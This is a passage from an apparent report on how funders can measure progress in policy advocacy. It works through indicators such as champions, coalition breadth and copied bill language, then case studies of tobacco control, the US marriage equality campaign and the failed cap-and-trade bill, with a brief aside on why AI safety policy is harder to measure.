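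Politicians can champion an issue in ways other than sponsoring bills. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, published a sample scorecard that gives a member of Congress between 1 and 5 points for each action on behalf of an issue. Attending an event earns 1 point and urging influential agency officials to promote the policy earns 5. The points reflect one hypothetical client's judgment, and adding them up can give odd results. A member who attends an event, posts a comment online, joins a press release and signs a letter gets 6 points, more than a member who only urges agency officials to promote the policy. It is better to record both each politician's total and the most demanding action they have taken.

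### Coalition breadth

Evaluators count a coalition's members and sort them by type, such as unions, businesses and churches. Advocates value a broad coalition because different partners contribute different things. When US telephone companies campaigned to abolish a 3% excise tax on phone service, they paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to represent it publicly. *Lobbying and Policy Change* reports that the campaign failed even though it had money, members and no explicit opposition. A similar alliance between drug companies and AIDS activists won more federal money for medicines.

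Across all 98 issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, the number of advocates on a side was only weakly linked to success, and the link was not statistically significant. Support from organisations on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbying groups made no difference. Mid-level allies inside government, such as subcommittee chairs or agency officials, did matter. Allies at the highest level did not predict success, partly because both sides often had them. A funder should therefore give more weight to the support of one new subcommittee chair than to 50 new names on a letter.

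### Hearings, bills and copied language

Hearings and bills are steps close to a policy decision, and legislatures publish records of both. A hearing shows that a committee chair gave the issue some of the committee's limited time, though the chair may have done so to attack the proposal. Introducing a bill usually takes only one willing legislator, and the 2005 sponsorship study found that proposals generally stayed on the agenda only briefly. A committee vote to advance a bill is much better evidence than its introduction.

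To trace where a bill's language came from, evaluators use software to compare its text with model bills, reports or letters that a grantee published earlier. A long shared passage is more direct evidence than any of the other signs that the drafters used the grantee's work. But both texts may have copied an older law, and legislators who adopt an idea in their own words leave no match. A nearly perfect match can also hide a defeat for the grantee, because changing "shall" to "may" in one sentence can turn a duty into an option.

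A grantee can inflate every one of these indicators, sometimes without meaning to deceive anyone:

| Indicator | How a grantee could inflate it | What would be harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Media coverage | Count its own opinion articles and every reprint | Front-page stories it did not place |
| Public opinion | Commission a poll that mentions benefits and no costs | A question that includes the cost |
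| Bellwether interviews | Nominate friends, or brief likely interviewees | A list of names that the grantee never sees |
| Policymaker ratings | Score generously after a warm meeting | Scores from someone outside the campaign |
| Sponsors and champions | Collect easy signatures and appearances | An action that carries a political cost |
| Coalition breadth | Sign up groups that only lend their names | Partners' own money or staff time |
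| Hearings | Ask a friendly chair to hold one | A hearing called by a former sceptic |
| Bills introduced | Place the same hopeless bill in many states | A committee vote in favour |
| Copied language | Put existing popular text into a model bill | New wording that survives into the final law |

### When a policy is popular but few voters put it first

*Measuring Political Will*, by Stachowiak, Afflerback and Howlett, describes political will as a combination of a politician's opinion, how strongly they hold it, and how important the issue is to them. A politician can sincerely support a bill but be unwilling to use political capital on it, for example by giving up another bill to get this one a vote, defying party leaders or risking a close election.

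Many people can support a policy without considering the issue a top priority. In April 2013, four months after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, the US Senate voted on a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers to sales at gun shows and online. It received 54 of the 60 votes it needed. National polls found that more than 80% of Americans supported wider checks, but only about 4% named guns when pollsters asked that month for the country's most important problem.

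Many of the signs had been good, including heavy media coverage of the shooting, sponsors from both parties and a president who campaigned for the proposal. But the attention did not produce agreement on a solution. The National Rifle Association responded to the same shooting by calling for armed guards in schools. Many people supported the proposal, but most of them did not feel strongly about it, while many opponents would vote on this issue alone. A senator from a rural state therefore probably had more to lose by voting yes than by voting no. In 2022, after another school shooting, Congress passed a narrower law that strengthened background checks on gun buyers under 21.

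Low salience hurts a proposal less when few people oppose it. *Lobbying and Policy Change* describes a law requiring new rules to protect hospital workers from needle injuries, which passed both houses of Congress with no votes against it. A poll showing wide support but low salience can therefore be encouraging for a technical reform and discouraging for one with determined opponents, so the evaluator also has to measure the opposition.

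### Measuring the organisation

Thomas Birkland, cited by Signé, found that whether a disaster opens a policy window depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to act. Evaluators therefore also measure capacity, meaning an organisation's ability to influence policy when it gets the chance. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen suggest counting how many supporters contact a policymaker when asked, and how often policymakers return the group's calls or seek its advice. Evaluators can also use questionnaires about the board, staff and strategy, but a group can usually answer these favourably more easily than it can get a busy official to ask for its help.

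These measures are especially relevant to movement-building grants. *Advocacy & Public Policy Grantmaking* (Beer, Ingargiola and Beer, 2012) distinguishes funders who want one particular policy from those who want to strengthen a field of advocates for future policy debates. For the second kind of funder, greater capacity is part of the grant's purpose. Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, advised funders in 2017 to set separate goals for capacity and policy progress from the start. Separate goals prevent a funder from quietly substituting one for the other when a campaign disappoints.

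There is little evidence on whether capacity predicts policy results. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen listed this as an open question in 2012. *Evaluation of public policy advocacy* (Jackson, 2014) argues from a five-year evaluation of business groups in Tanzania that tracking the groups' tactics and growing capacity reveals progress a funder would otherwise miss. Such tracking is useful for coaching grantees, but the evaluation does not show that groups with higher scores later won more often.

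The best figures come from *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which measured resources such as money, lobbyists and members. The advantage came from having more than the other side. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised the estimated chance of winning at least a modest change within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years there was no significant link. A small group with excellent judgment would score badly on these measures of size, so the result neither confirms nor refutes Teles and Schmitt's advice to back organisations that can adapt.

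Reputation may capture judgment better, but people tend to revise it after the result. Brookings' *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (2016) asked people involved in state education battles to rate the influence of several advocacy groups and a placebo, an organisation that had played no part. Respondents could tell the real groups from the placebo, but they generally rated groups on the winning side as more effective. A funder who wants to use reputation as a predictor should therefore collect ratings before the vote, since ratings from the same people a month later may mostly reflect who won.

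## Tobacco control: measuring campaigns before smoking fell

Knowing who won distorts histories of campaigns as well as ratings of advocates. One remedy is a fixed-date review, in which a reviewer judges a past campaign using only evidence available before a chosen date. The reviewer decides whether to renew the grant before looking at what happened next. It is fairer to set the dates by a rule, such as every grant renewal, because a reviewer who picks a day shortly before a famous victory will nearly always conclude that funders should be patient.

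A fixed-date review is still subject to survivorship bias, because reviewers tend to pick famous campaigns, which are usually famous because they won. Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013) notes that Joel Fleishman's 2007 book on foundations listed the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's work against smoking among twelve "high-impact" initiatives. The tobacco campaigns can show what funders can measure midway and how reliable those measurements proved, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

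Accounts written after a victory can also give a funder too much credit. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco* says the foundation's money hastened smoking bans on airplanes, among other changes. But Congress had banned smoking on most domestic flights by early 1990, before the foundation's programme began. According to Bridgespan (2017), more than 500 municipalities had also passed ordinances to protect nonsmokers by 1992, when the programme was a year old.

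### The American Stop Smoking Intervention Study

The evaluation of the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST) is the fullest attempt to measure a policy movement while it was still under way. The National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, ran ASSIST from 1991 to 1999 with the American Cancer Society, a charity. The project paid state health departments to build coalitions and work for smoke-free places, higher cigarette taxes, limits on advertising and fewer sales to minors.

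According to the National Cancer Institute's *American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST) Evaluation*, 35 states applied, 23 met the criteria, and there was money for 17. Five were in the Northeast (Maine, Massachusetts, Rhode Island, New York and New Jersey), four in the South (Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas), five in the Midwest (Michigan, Indiana, Wisconsin, Minnesota and Missouri) and three in the West (Colorado, New Mexico and Washington). The 17 states had 91 million people, more than a third of the US population. After two years of planning, they carried out their programmes from November 1993 to September 1999. The project cost $128 million. Over the same period, tobacco companies spent about $47 billion on marketing nationwide.

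The evaluators compared these states with the other 33 and the District of Columbia. The states were not assigned at random, and those keen enough to apply might have reduced smoking faster anyway. *Impact of the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study on cigarette consumption*, an interim study from 1997, found that cigarette prices and consumption per person had been nearly identical in the two groups before 1993, which is somewhat reassuring. That comparison left out California, which already had a large programme of its own.

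Stillman and Carol Schmitt write in *The ASSIST Evaluation*, the closing chapter of the institute's 2006 monograph, that the evaluation began several years after the project did, on a limited budget. The project had not collected information on how each state carried out its programme, so the evaluators could compare results but couldn't say which activities had produced them.

### How the evaluators built the two indices

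A statistical model comparing just 51 places could include only a few factors, so the evaluators reduced each state's policies to one number and the strength of its programme to another.

The Initial Outcomes Index measured policy, an interim outcome. Stillman and Schmitt, in *The ASSIST Evaluation Project*, list its three parts:

- the total price of cigarettes
- the percentage of workers whose workplaces were completely smoke-free
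- a rating of state and local laws on clean indoor air

Combining them made the analysis possible but hid which part had changed. Cigarette companies also affect prices. After they signed a national settlement with the states in November 1998, prices rose across the country, which would have raised the final 1999 scores even in states where campaigners had achieved nothing.

The Strength of Tobacco Control index measured the programmes. Stillman, Schmitt and colleagues describe its design in *The Strength of Tobacco Control Index*. A panel of experts rated 27 possible measures from 1 to 5 on how central each was to this kind of programme, how well research supported it, and how easy its data would be to collect. The panel kept 14 and grouped them under resources, capacity and efforts. Resources meant money and full-time staff. Capacity included support from the governor and legislators, staff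 experience, and relations between agencies. Efforts included briefing newspaper editors, training local groups and advocating for policies. A second panel checked the choices and helped write the questionnaires.

The evaluators collected these data only in 1999, and without an earlier score for comparison, the index can't show whether ASSIST made state programmes stronger. By then the two groups had almost the same average, and Arizona and California, which were not in ASSIST, had the highest scores. According to *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, researchers measured the index again in 2002, 2004 and 2006. A funder that wants to know whether its grants build capacity needs to measure capacity before it makes the first grant.

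### What happened to smoking

The evaluators published their main results in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* in 2003. The averages below come from Stillman and Schmitt and count every state equally, whatever its size:

| Measure | 17 ASSIST states | Other states and DC |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who smoked, 1992–93 | 25.2% | 24.4% |
| Adults who smoked, 1998–99 | 22.2% | 22.3% |
| Change in smoking | −3.02 points | −2.11 points |
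| Change in policy index | +4.47 | +3.85 |
| Programme strength, 1999 | 0.06 | −0.03 |

Smoking fell by 0.91 percentage points more in the ASSIST states than in other states. Each group's change has a standard error of 0.33 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 1.8 points. The effect was statistically significant in the evaluators' full model, which adjusted for other differences between states. But smoking was slightly more common in the ASSIST states at the start, so some of their larger fall may have been a return towards the average.

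The size of the benefit is much less certain than the official summary implies. The National Cancer Institute estimated that there would have been 1,213,000 fewer smokers if every state had taken part. That is roughly what one gets by applying the unadjusted 0.91-point gap to all adults in the other states. The 2003 paper gives an estimate of 278,700 fewer smokers, which would correspond to a gap of about 0.2 points.

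Tobacco policies in the ASSIST states improved faster than those in other states only in 1993 and 1994, and after that the two groups improved at a similar rate. One explanation is that the other states copied them. The ASSIST coordinating centre held 17 national training workshops and conferences, some open to every state. In 1994 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, began funding nearly all the states outside ASSIST, with grants averaging $360,000 a year. If those states acted because of ASSIST, the comparison understates what it achieved, but the data don't show whether they did. Evaluations of any movement whose ideas spread will have the same problem. A funder can prepare for it by recording from the start where other places get their money and model laws.

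The evaluators found that states whose policies improved more had larger falls in cigarettes sold per person. This is some support for using policy change as a surrogate for better health. But the policy index included price, and higher prices reduce sales, so price alone would have produced some of this link.

The link with the share of people who smoke is much weaker. Across the 51 places in Stillman and Schmitt's appendix, the correlation between improvement on the policy index and the fall in smoking is close to zero, at about 0.05. Smoking fell by only half a percentage point in New Jersey, which had one of the largest policy gains, and by more than four points in Nevada, which had one of the smallest.

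The state figures were too imprecise to show whether the policies had failed. They came from a census survey that, according to *Changes in smoking prevalence among U.S. adults by state and region*, covers over 50,000 households a month. Even so, the change in a typical state had a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Sampling error alone would produce about as much variation between states as the survey found. The evaluators could estimate an average difference between two groups of states, but nobody could reliably say which state's campaign had worked best.

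They also could not reliably score each state for the tobacco industry's efforts to block new laws, because the lobbying budgets they obtained were incomplete and covered no years after 1997.

### The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's campaigns

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large US health funder, spent nearly $700 million on tobacco control between 1991 and 2009. It wanted higher taxes, smoke-free laws, better access to help with quitting, and federal regulation of tobacco. It began by approving $5 million in January 1992 for research on tobacco policy. One of these grants funded work by the economist Frank Chaloupka, which showed that higher prices reduced smoking among teenagers and young adults. Campaigners used this kind of evidence to argue for higher taxes.

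The foundation's largest programme, the $99 million SmokeLess States, began in 1993 with coalitions in 19 states and eventually funded 42. Unlike ASSIST, it mainly paid health charities and their partners, which were freer than state health departments to campaign for particular laws. The foundation's money couldn't be used for lobbying, so the partner charities paid for it. The foundation also gave $20 million in 1996 to start the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids and another $50 million in 1999, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005).

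In 2009 the foundation hired outside evaluators to assess this work. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011) says that credit cannot be fairly assigned to any one funder or advocate, so the evaluators assessed what all of them had achieved together. For the same project, Chaloupka (2011) estimated that new taxes, smoke-free laws and the price rises after the settlement had led to 5.3 million fewer smokers by 2010. About a quarter of that reduction came from the settlement. The estimate compares the United States with what it would have been like without any of these policies, so it does not measure the foundation's own contribution.

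Chaloupka also estimated that the policies had prevented about 60,000 deaths by 2010 and would prevent 2.1 million by 2063. So nearly 20 years after the first grants, the policies had prevented less than 3% of the predicted total. A funder who waited for the final outcome would have waited about 70 years.

In a rough illustration, Karnofsky divided the $700 million by 10 million fewer smokers to get a cost of $70 per person, but warned that nobody had checked the figures. With the 5.3 million estimate, the cost is about $130 per person. Both costs are calculated as if the foundation deserved all the credit. If it deserved a tenth, the second would be about $1,300, and we can't tell from the evaluations whether a tenth is too high or too low.

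The 2013 report for Open Philanthropy found that the foundation's documents contained little about how grantees had won new laws, while histories of tobacco politics contained little about philanthropy. The main exception was the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, whose part in the settlement talks with the industry was documented. The foundation had evaluated nearly every major programme, but mostly one at a time and without the records of political decisions that would have helped establish its contribution.

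### A review dated 30 June 1998

By mid-1998 the foundation had been funding tobacco work for seven years, and the largest federal effort had just failed. Senator John McCain's bill would have raised cigarette prices by $1.10 a pack over five years and confirmed the power of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco. On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate on it, three fewer than the 60 required.

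A reviewer should complete the first two columns of this table before looking at the third:

| Known by 30 June 1998 | A reasonable reading then | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| The McCain bill has failed | A serious defeat, though with majority support | Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009 |
| Four states have settled lawsuits against tobacco companies, and many more are suing | The courts may succeed where Congress failed | The other 46 states settled in November 1998 |
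| The FDA has claimed authority over nicotine, and the industry is challenging it | Promising but insecure | The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000 |
| The interim study found about 7% lower cigarette consumption in ASSIST states | The best available sign that state campaigns work | The final evaluation did not list lower consumption in ASSIST states among its findings |
| Smoking among high school students has risen from 27.5% in 1991 to 36.4% in 1997 | Bad news for a programme meant to protect children | The rate fell to about 20% by 2007 |

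The failed bill should not have changed the estimate much, since most contested federal proposals fail within four years. The rise in teenage smoking, which a federal school survey had just reported, was more worrying because preventing children from starting was one of the foundation's main aims. But teenage smoking can rise nationally while grants are helping, so the comparison between states was better evidence, and at the time it favoured the campaigns.

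The case for renewing the grants was good, mainly because higher cigarette prices were known to reduce smoking and there were several ways to raise them. If Congress wouldn't act, states could tax cigarettes, and the lawsuits might force companies to charge more. The state coalitions could also work for smoke-free laws whatever Congress did. A reviewer could reasonably have renewed the grants while admitting that there was little evidence of what the foundation had contributed.

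This decision would have looked brilliant five months later, when the settlement required the companies to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years. But the settlement grew out of a lawsuit that Mississippi filed in 1994, so a reviewer who had expected victory in Congress would have correctly predicted progress but not how it would come. One of the most encouraging pieces of evidence, the 7% difference in consumption, also did not hold up. The ASSIST states had higher cigarette prices by 1994, and Massachusetts had approved a tax increase before the project's main phase began, which may explain part of the early gap.

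This date also makes patient funders look good because a victory followed so soon. Karnofsky found little visible progress on the foundation's goals until after 1996, so a reviewer in 1995 would have had much less reason for confidence. A review at the end of 2009 would also have been discouraging, because smoking had stopped falling in 2004 and had risen slightly in 2008 and 2009, and many of the state coalitions had faded after their grants ended. Yet by 2022 fewer than 12% of adults smoked. A funder that reviewed the programme only once could have reached very different conclusions depending on the date.

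### What other movements lack

Tobacco was unusually easy to measure. Smoking causes deaths that doctors can count, and researchers had tracked it for decades. The ASSIST evaluators used sales figures to estimate consumption in every state every two months. Campaigners also had a remedy, higher taxes, whose effects economists could estimate because people smoke less when the price goes up. A funder in 1998 could therefore work out roughly what a new tax would achieve before it passed.

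Marriage equality campaigners had no such remedy, since nobody had a reliable estimate of how many votes a given amount of advertising or canvassing would win. But their final goal was much closer to the law, so once a state allowed same-sex couples to marry, an evaluator could see the main benefit without a health model. US criminal justice reformers can use long-running data on crime and imprisonment, but they do not agree on the harm to be reduced, because people who want fewer prisoners may disagree about how much extra crime, if any, they would accept in return.

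AI safety policy lacks more of these advantages. Researchers can count some present harms, such as fraud, but the catastrophes that many funders most want to prevent have not happened, so there is no death rate to track. AI policy also has no rule like the cigarette tax, whose effect on risk researchers have measured many times. Someone could build a policy index for AI by scoring each country's laws on testing, reporting and security, but they would have to choose the weights by judgment. For catastrophic risk, they would have no data like cigarette sales to check those weights against.

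## Marriage equality: telling progress from failure during years of defeat

Campaigners for same-sex marriage in the United States lost nearly every statewide vote on the issue until November 2012, when they won in four states on the same day. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples everywhere in the country could marry. For more than ten years, the campaign's funders repeatedly had to decide after a defeat whether to keep paying for it.

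*Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018), written for Open Philanthropy, reviews histories of the campaign and retrospectives by the groups and funders involved. Soskis did not interview the participants, and insiders wrote many of the sources.

### The funders and their plan

Foundations had little to do with the first big victory. In 1990 three couples in Hawaii set out to challenge the state's refusal to let them marry. The two national legal groups they approached turned them down, so they raised small donations locally. In 1993 Hawaii's supreme court ruled that the state needed a compelling reason for its ban. Opponents reacted quickly, and by 2000 thirty states had passed laws against recognising same-sex marriages and Congress had passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied them federal recognition.

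In 2001 the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, a California foundation, gave the lawyer Evan Wolfson $2.5 million to start Freedom to Marry, which worked only on this issue. The fund had first offered $10 million if other donors matched it, but Wolfson could not find enough donors. This is good evidence that nobody else would have made the grant. Freedom to Marry's income stayed between $1.2 million and $1.5 million a year until 2009.

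In March 2004 several foundations formed the Civil Marriage Collaborative to pool some of their grants. They included the Haas, Jr. Fund, the Ford Foundation and the Gill Foundation, which the software entrepreneur Tim Gill founded. The Collaborative made 19 grants worth $935,000 in its first year. According to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, it grew from 11 funders to 14 and pooled more than $20 million in all, while its members invested over $153 million. The pooled money paid for public education and very little lobbying.

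The funders and the main gay rights groups did not agree on a plan until 2005, when the Gill Foundation called them to a meeting in Denver. Their plan divided the 50 states by how much each could realistically achieve:

- 10 states would allow same-sex marriage
- 10 would allow civil unions
- 10 would give couples some lesser form of recognition
- 20 would see a real shift in public opinion and in the strength of local groups

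Campaigners planned to start in the courts of states where opponents would find it hardest to overturn a ruling by popular vote, and to work on state legislatures at the same time. They would go to Congress or the Supreme Court only after winning enough states. The plan gave funders interim outcomes they could count, including some for states where campaigners could not win marriage itself.

### A review dated 31 December 2004

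Eight weeks earlier, voters in eleven states had approved bans on same-sex marriage, with about 70% in favour on average. President George W. Bush had backed a similar amendment to the US Constitution and won re-election, and some Democrats blamed the marriage issue for their loss. Several gay rights groups wanted to retreat. State campaigners reported that it had become harder to get money from the Human Rights Campaign, a large national group that had supported them.

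The courts were more encouraging. In 2003 the US Supreme Court had struck down laws against gay sex, and the highest court in Massachusetts had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Weddings began there in May 2004. A new coalition, MassEquality, was raising a lot of money to defend the ruling against a constitutional amendment. National support for same-sex marriage had also grown, from 27% in 1996 to 35% in 1999 and 42% in May 2004, according to Gallup, and younger adults were much more supportive than older ones.

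The eleven defeats in 2004 were weak evidence of whether the campaign would eventually succeed. Most people in those states opposed same-sex marriage, so campaigners would almost certainly have lost the votes whether or not they were going to win ten years later. But the defeats did damage the campaign, because most of the bans went into state constitutions, where only another popular vote or a federal court could remove them. The Massachusetts ruling had helped provoke the bans, so a reviewer had to ask whether winning in one state was setting the campaign back in others.

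A careful funder could have renewed the grants on condition that the groups chose states where opponents could not easily force a vote. The funders did something close to this in 2005.

### A review dated 31 December 2008

In May 2008 California's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage. In November voters overturned the ruling by passing Proposition 8 with 52% of the vote. Lack of money is a poor explanation for the defeat, since the measure's opponents had raised more than $44 million and its supporters about $39 million. Early polls had suggested the measure would fail. Florida and Arizona passed bans on the same day. Only Massachusetts and Connecticut now allowed same-sex marriage, and the president-elect, Barack Obama, said he was against it.

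A national Gallup poll in May 2008 had found 40% support for same-sex marriage, down slightly from four years earlier. A reviewer who looked only at the years since the Collaborative began would have seen no progress in public opinion either.

The best sign of progress was in California's election results. In 2000, 61% of voters there had approved a similar ban, so support had fallen nine points in eight years. At that rate, a majority would reject a ban within about two years. The comparison is rough, because the earlier vote took place in a March primary with a different electorate. The 2008 exit poll also showed that 61% of voters under 30 opposed Proposition 8, while 61% of those aged 65 and over supported it.

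Campaigners had also shown that they could win legislative votes, both to gain marriage rights and to protect them. California's legislature had approved same-sex marriage in 2005, though the governor vetoed the bill, and the Massachusetts legislature had blocked the constitutional amendment in 2007. In 2006, Gill's political fund had targeted 70 candidates, 50 of whom lost. How much the fund contributed to those defeats is unclear, because Democrats did well across the country that year.

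A reviewer had better reasons than in 2004 to think the goal was achievable, but the campaign's methods were now in doubt because it had lost despite starting ahead in the polls and raising more money than its opponents. The sensible decision was to renew the funding and find out what had gone wrong with the argument. Even that would have looked foolish a year later, after voters in Maine repealed a same-sex marriage law and the New York Senate rejected a similar bill.

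### The message research

Funders had begun to study the problem before Proposition 8. One study for the Gill Foundation found that 57% of respondents thought gay Americans did not share their basic values. From 2006 the Collaborative and its members paid for focus groups, interviews lasting several hours, and tests of advertisements in California.

In one of these tests, campaigners made an advertisement meant to create empathy for gay couples. They broadcast it in one county and used another as a control. After a week, support for same-sex marriage had risen by 11 points in the first county and not changed in the second. The first county was later the only one in Southern California to reject Proposition 8.

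This was better evidence than most campaigns have, but it compared only two places. If pollsters interviewed 500 people in each county before and after, sampling error alone would leave the effect anywhere between about 2 and 20 points. Local news that week could also have affected the result, and a change measured after a week may fade before an election.

After the defeats of 2008 and 2009, Freedom to Marry's Thalia Zepatos and the pollster Lisa Grove reanalysed more than 85 data sets from state campaigns. They found that arguments about legal rights and benefits did not persuade many straight voters, who thought of their own marriages in terms of love and commitment. The new advertisements were therefore about love and commitment, and often featured relatives of gay couples describing how they had changed their minds. Campaigners tried the approach in Oregon and then shared it with more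 than 40 partner organisations.

### Did the new message win the 2012 votes?

In November 2012 the campaign won in Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington after more than thirty defeats at the ballot. But the message was not the only thing that had changed since Proposition 8:

- The four campaigns raised nearly $42 million and their opponents about $11 million, whereas in California the two sides had been nearly equal.
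- Obama had endorsed same-sex marriage in May. Polls recorded a rise of up to 10 points among black voters almost immediately, which may have decided the close vote in Maryland.
- The Collaborative had halved the number of states it funded and required groups to show by polling that they had a realistic chance. This would have raised its success rate even if the advertisements had done nothing.
- National support had grown. As Soskis points out, a national poll first found a majority in favour in August 2010, before most of the new advertising.

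The Collaborative commissioned an evaluation, which found its strongest evidence in Maine. From 2010 to early 2012, before the ballot campaign began, the only money spent there went to public education. Support rose from 47% in November 2009 to 53% in June 2011 and stayed there until the vote. But support rose no faster in Maine than in places where the Collaborative spent nothing. Gallup's national figure rose from 40% in May 2009 to 53% in May 2011, then fell to 50% a year later.

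In Washington, the campaign itself estimated that its educational advertising added one to three points of support. If all those supporters would otherwise have voted no, the advertising widened the margin by two to six points. The measure won by more than seven points, so it would probably have passed without the advertising.

Maryland complicates the funders' account. Freedom to Marry gave the campaign there no money because the state did not meet its standards for financial help, but the campaign won there too. It used the new message research and had money from the Human Rights Campaign and strong support from the governor. The new message probably helped in all four states, but nobody has shown that it changed the result in any of them.

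### What the other explanations leave for philanthropy

Candid's *Funding the Marriage Equality Movement* calls the Collaborative one of the key funders behind the change from majority opposition in 2001 to 57% support in 2015. That change has at least four other possible explanations.

Generational replacement can raise support without anyone changing their mind, as older opponents die and younger supporters reach voting age. Suppose new adults replace 1.5% of the electorate each year, and that 60% of them support same-sex marriage, compared with 20% of the voters who die. National support would rise by 0.6 points a year, or about 11 points between 1996 and 2015. It actually rose by about 30 points, which fits the campaign's own estimate, based on its polling, that at least half of the shift came from people changing their minds.

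Many of them changed their minds because they knew someone gay. This was the reason people gave most often, according to the historian Nathaniel Frank, whose work Soskis draws on. Gill called the growing number of people coming out to friends and family "by far" the most important force. Paid organisers arranged some conversations between gay constituents and legislators, but most people who came out did so without help from a foundation.

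Popular culture may have had a similar effect. Vice President Joe Biden said the television comedy *Will & Grace* did more to educate the public than almost anything else. *Audacious philanthropy* also mentions favourable portrayals of gay characters, as well as activist networks left over from the fight against HIV/AIDS. Grants to gay rights groups over several decades may have contributed to this wider change, but nobody has estimated how much.

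Litigation is harder to separate from philanthropy, because foundations supported some of the legal groups. But outsiders brought several of the decisive cases against the movement's advice. When a new group announced a federal lawsuit against Proposition 8 in 2009, nine gay rights organisations publicly opposed it, and Gill criticised it at a fundraising event. Hollywood donors paid for much of the case, which restored same-sex marriage in California in 2013. That year the Supreme Court also struck down the central part of the Defense of Marriage Act in a suit by Edie Windsor. Leading groups had told Windsor it was the wrong time, and a private lawyer took her case for free.

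The funders' state campaigns still seem to have helped in court. In the Windsor and Obergefell decisions, Justice Anthony Kennedy referred to the marriage laws and lawsuits that had spread through the states. Soskis concludes that the campaign would probably not have won so much so quickly without philanthropy, but leaves open whether it would have won eventually.

It is therefore safer to credit the funders with speeding up the victory than with causing the whole change in opinion. The case for crediting them is strongest for the early Haas grant, because other foundations had a chance to fund the work and declined. The case is also good for the money behind the 2011 legislative campaign in New York, because a similar bill had failed two years earlier and campaigners had helped unseat three senators who voted against it. But political donations, rather than philanthropy, paid for part of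 that work. The case is weaker for the advertising, because public support was rising quickly without it. A later section explains how evaluators weigh causes like these against one another.

### Cap and trade: better prospects and a worse result

At the end of 2008, most observers would have thought the campaign for a federal climate law much closer to success than the campaign for marriage equality. Climate advocates wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total carbon emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Both presidential candidates had supported cap-and-trade. More than two dozen large companies and environmental groups had formed the US Climate Action Partnership to negotiate a detailed proposal. Major foundations had committed over $1.1 billion over five years to a new climate foundation, ClimateWorks, though its work extended well beyond this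 campaign.

The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. Thirteen months later the Democratic leader in the Senate gave up, because no version could get near the 60 votes it needed.

The political scientist Theda Skocpol examined the climate bill's failure in *Naming the Problem* (2013), a report that the Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. Like Teles and Schmitt, she compares the bill with health care reform. She rejects the popular explanation that the recession caused the failure, because the recession did not stop health reform. She also rejects the popular claim that Obama neglected the climate bill, because the White House helped round up votes for it in the House months before doing the same for health reform.

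Skocpol argues that the climate campaign misjudged the Republican Party. Some Democratic senators from coal and oil states were certain to oppose the bill, so it needed Republican votes. The campaign expected its business partners to win those votes, as Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) also reports. But by then Republican politicians had more to fear from conservative voters and donors than from companies that wanted a deal.

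Some of the evidence for this was available before 2009. The League of Conservation Voters scores every member of Congress from 0 to 100 on environmental votes. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000, and kept growing. Senator John McCain had sponsored two cap-and-trade bills, but from 2007 his scores fell below even those of the Republican leaders. Polls also showed that scepticism about climate change rose sharply among Republican voters between 2006 and 2008.

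Health reformers had a national network of unions and community groups, Health Care for America Now, which cost $47 million over two years. The network kept pressing Democrats in their home districts when the health bill nearly collapsed. Climate funders had spent far more, but mostly on expertise, negotiations and advertising. Skocpol concludes that the next climate campaign would need a similar network.

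This advice is less convincing than the diagnosis. Health reform passed the Senate with votes only from Democrats and their two independent allies. A network that strengthens the resolve of nervous Democrats would not obviously have won over Republicans who feared primary challenges from the right.

Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* accepted most of Skocpol's argument but pointed out that many people outside the environmental movement also failed to foresee the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that emerged in early 2009. A reviewer at the end of 2008 could not fairly blame the campaign for failing to predict it. In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, the climate activist Bill McKibben replied that getting a bill through Congress was at best half the task, because a small price on carbon would no longer achieve enough. If McKibben was right, the funders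 had also overestimated what a victory would be worth.

### The signs that separated the two campaigns

| Sign at the end of 2008 | Same-sex marriage | Cap and trade |
|---|---|---|
| President-elect | Opposed | In favour |
| Allies | Gay rights groups, some of them divided over strategy | Large companies and large environmental groups |
| Latest major vote | 48% in California | 48 senators, 12 short of the number needed |
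| Trend in earlier votes | Opposition in California down nine points since 2000 | 43 senators in 2003, 38 in 2005, 48 in 2008 |
| Public opinion | Up since 1996, flat since 2004 | Concern rising until 2007, then falling |
| People still to be won over | Young voters already mostly in favour | Republican voters and politicians moving away |
| Ways to win | Courts, legislatures and ballots in many states, then federal courts | A Senate supermajority for a national cap |

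A funder who scored the two movements on their champions, coalition breadth and money would have ranked cap and trade well ahead of marriage equality. Even the Senate vote count for cap and trade had improved. Marriage equality had less conspicuous advantages. The people its campaigners still had to persuade were becoming easier to reach, and the campaigners could lose in one state and try again in another. Climate campaigners also had options outside Congress, such as state programmes and federal regulation, but none could produce the national cap they wanted.

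Hindsight makes these two signs look clearer than they were. Polls on marriage were mixed in 2008, and a sensible reviewer could have expected another decade of defeats. Two campaigns are also too few to show whether the same signs would be reliable elsewhere.

### The climate law of 2022

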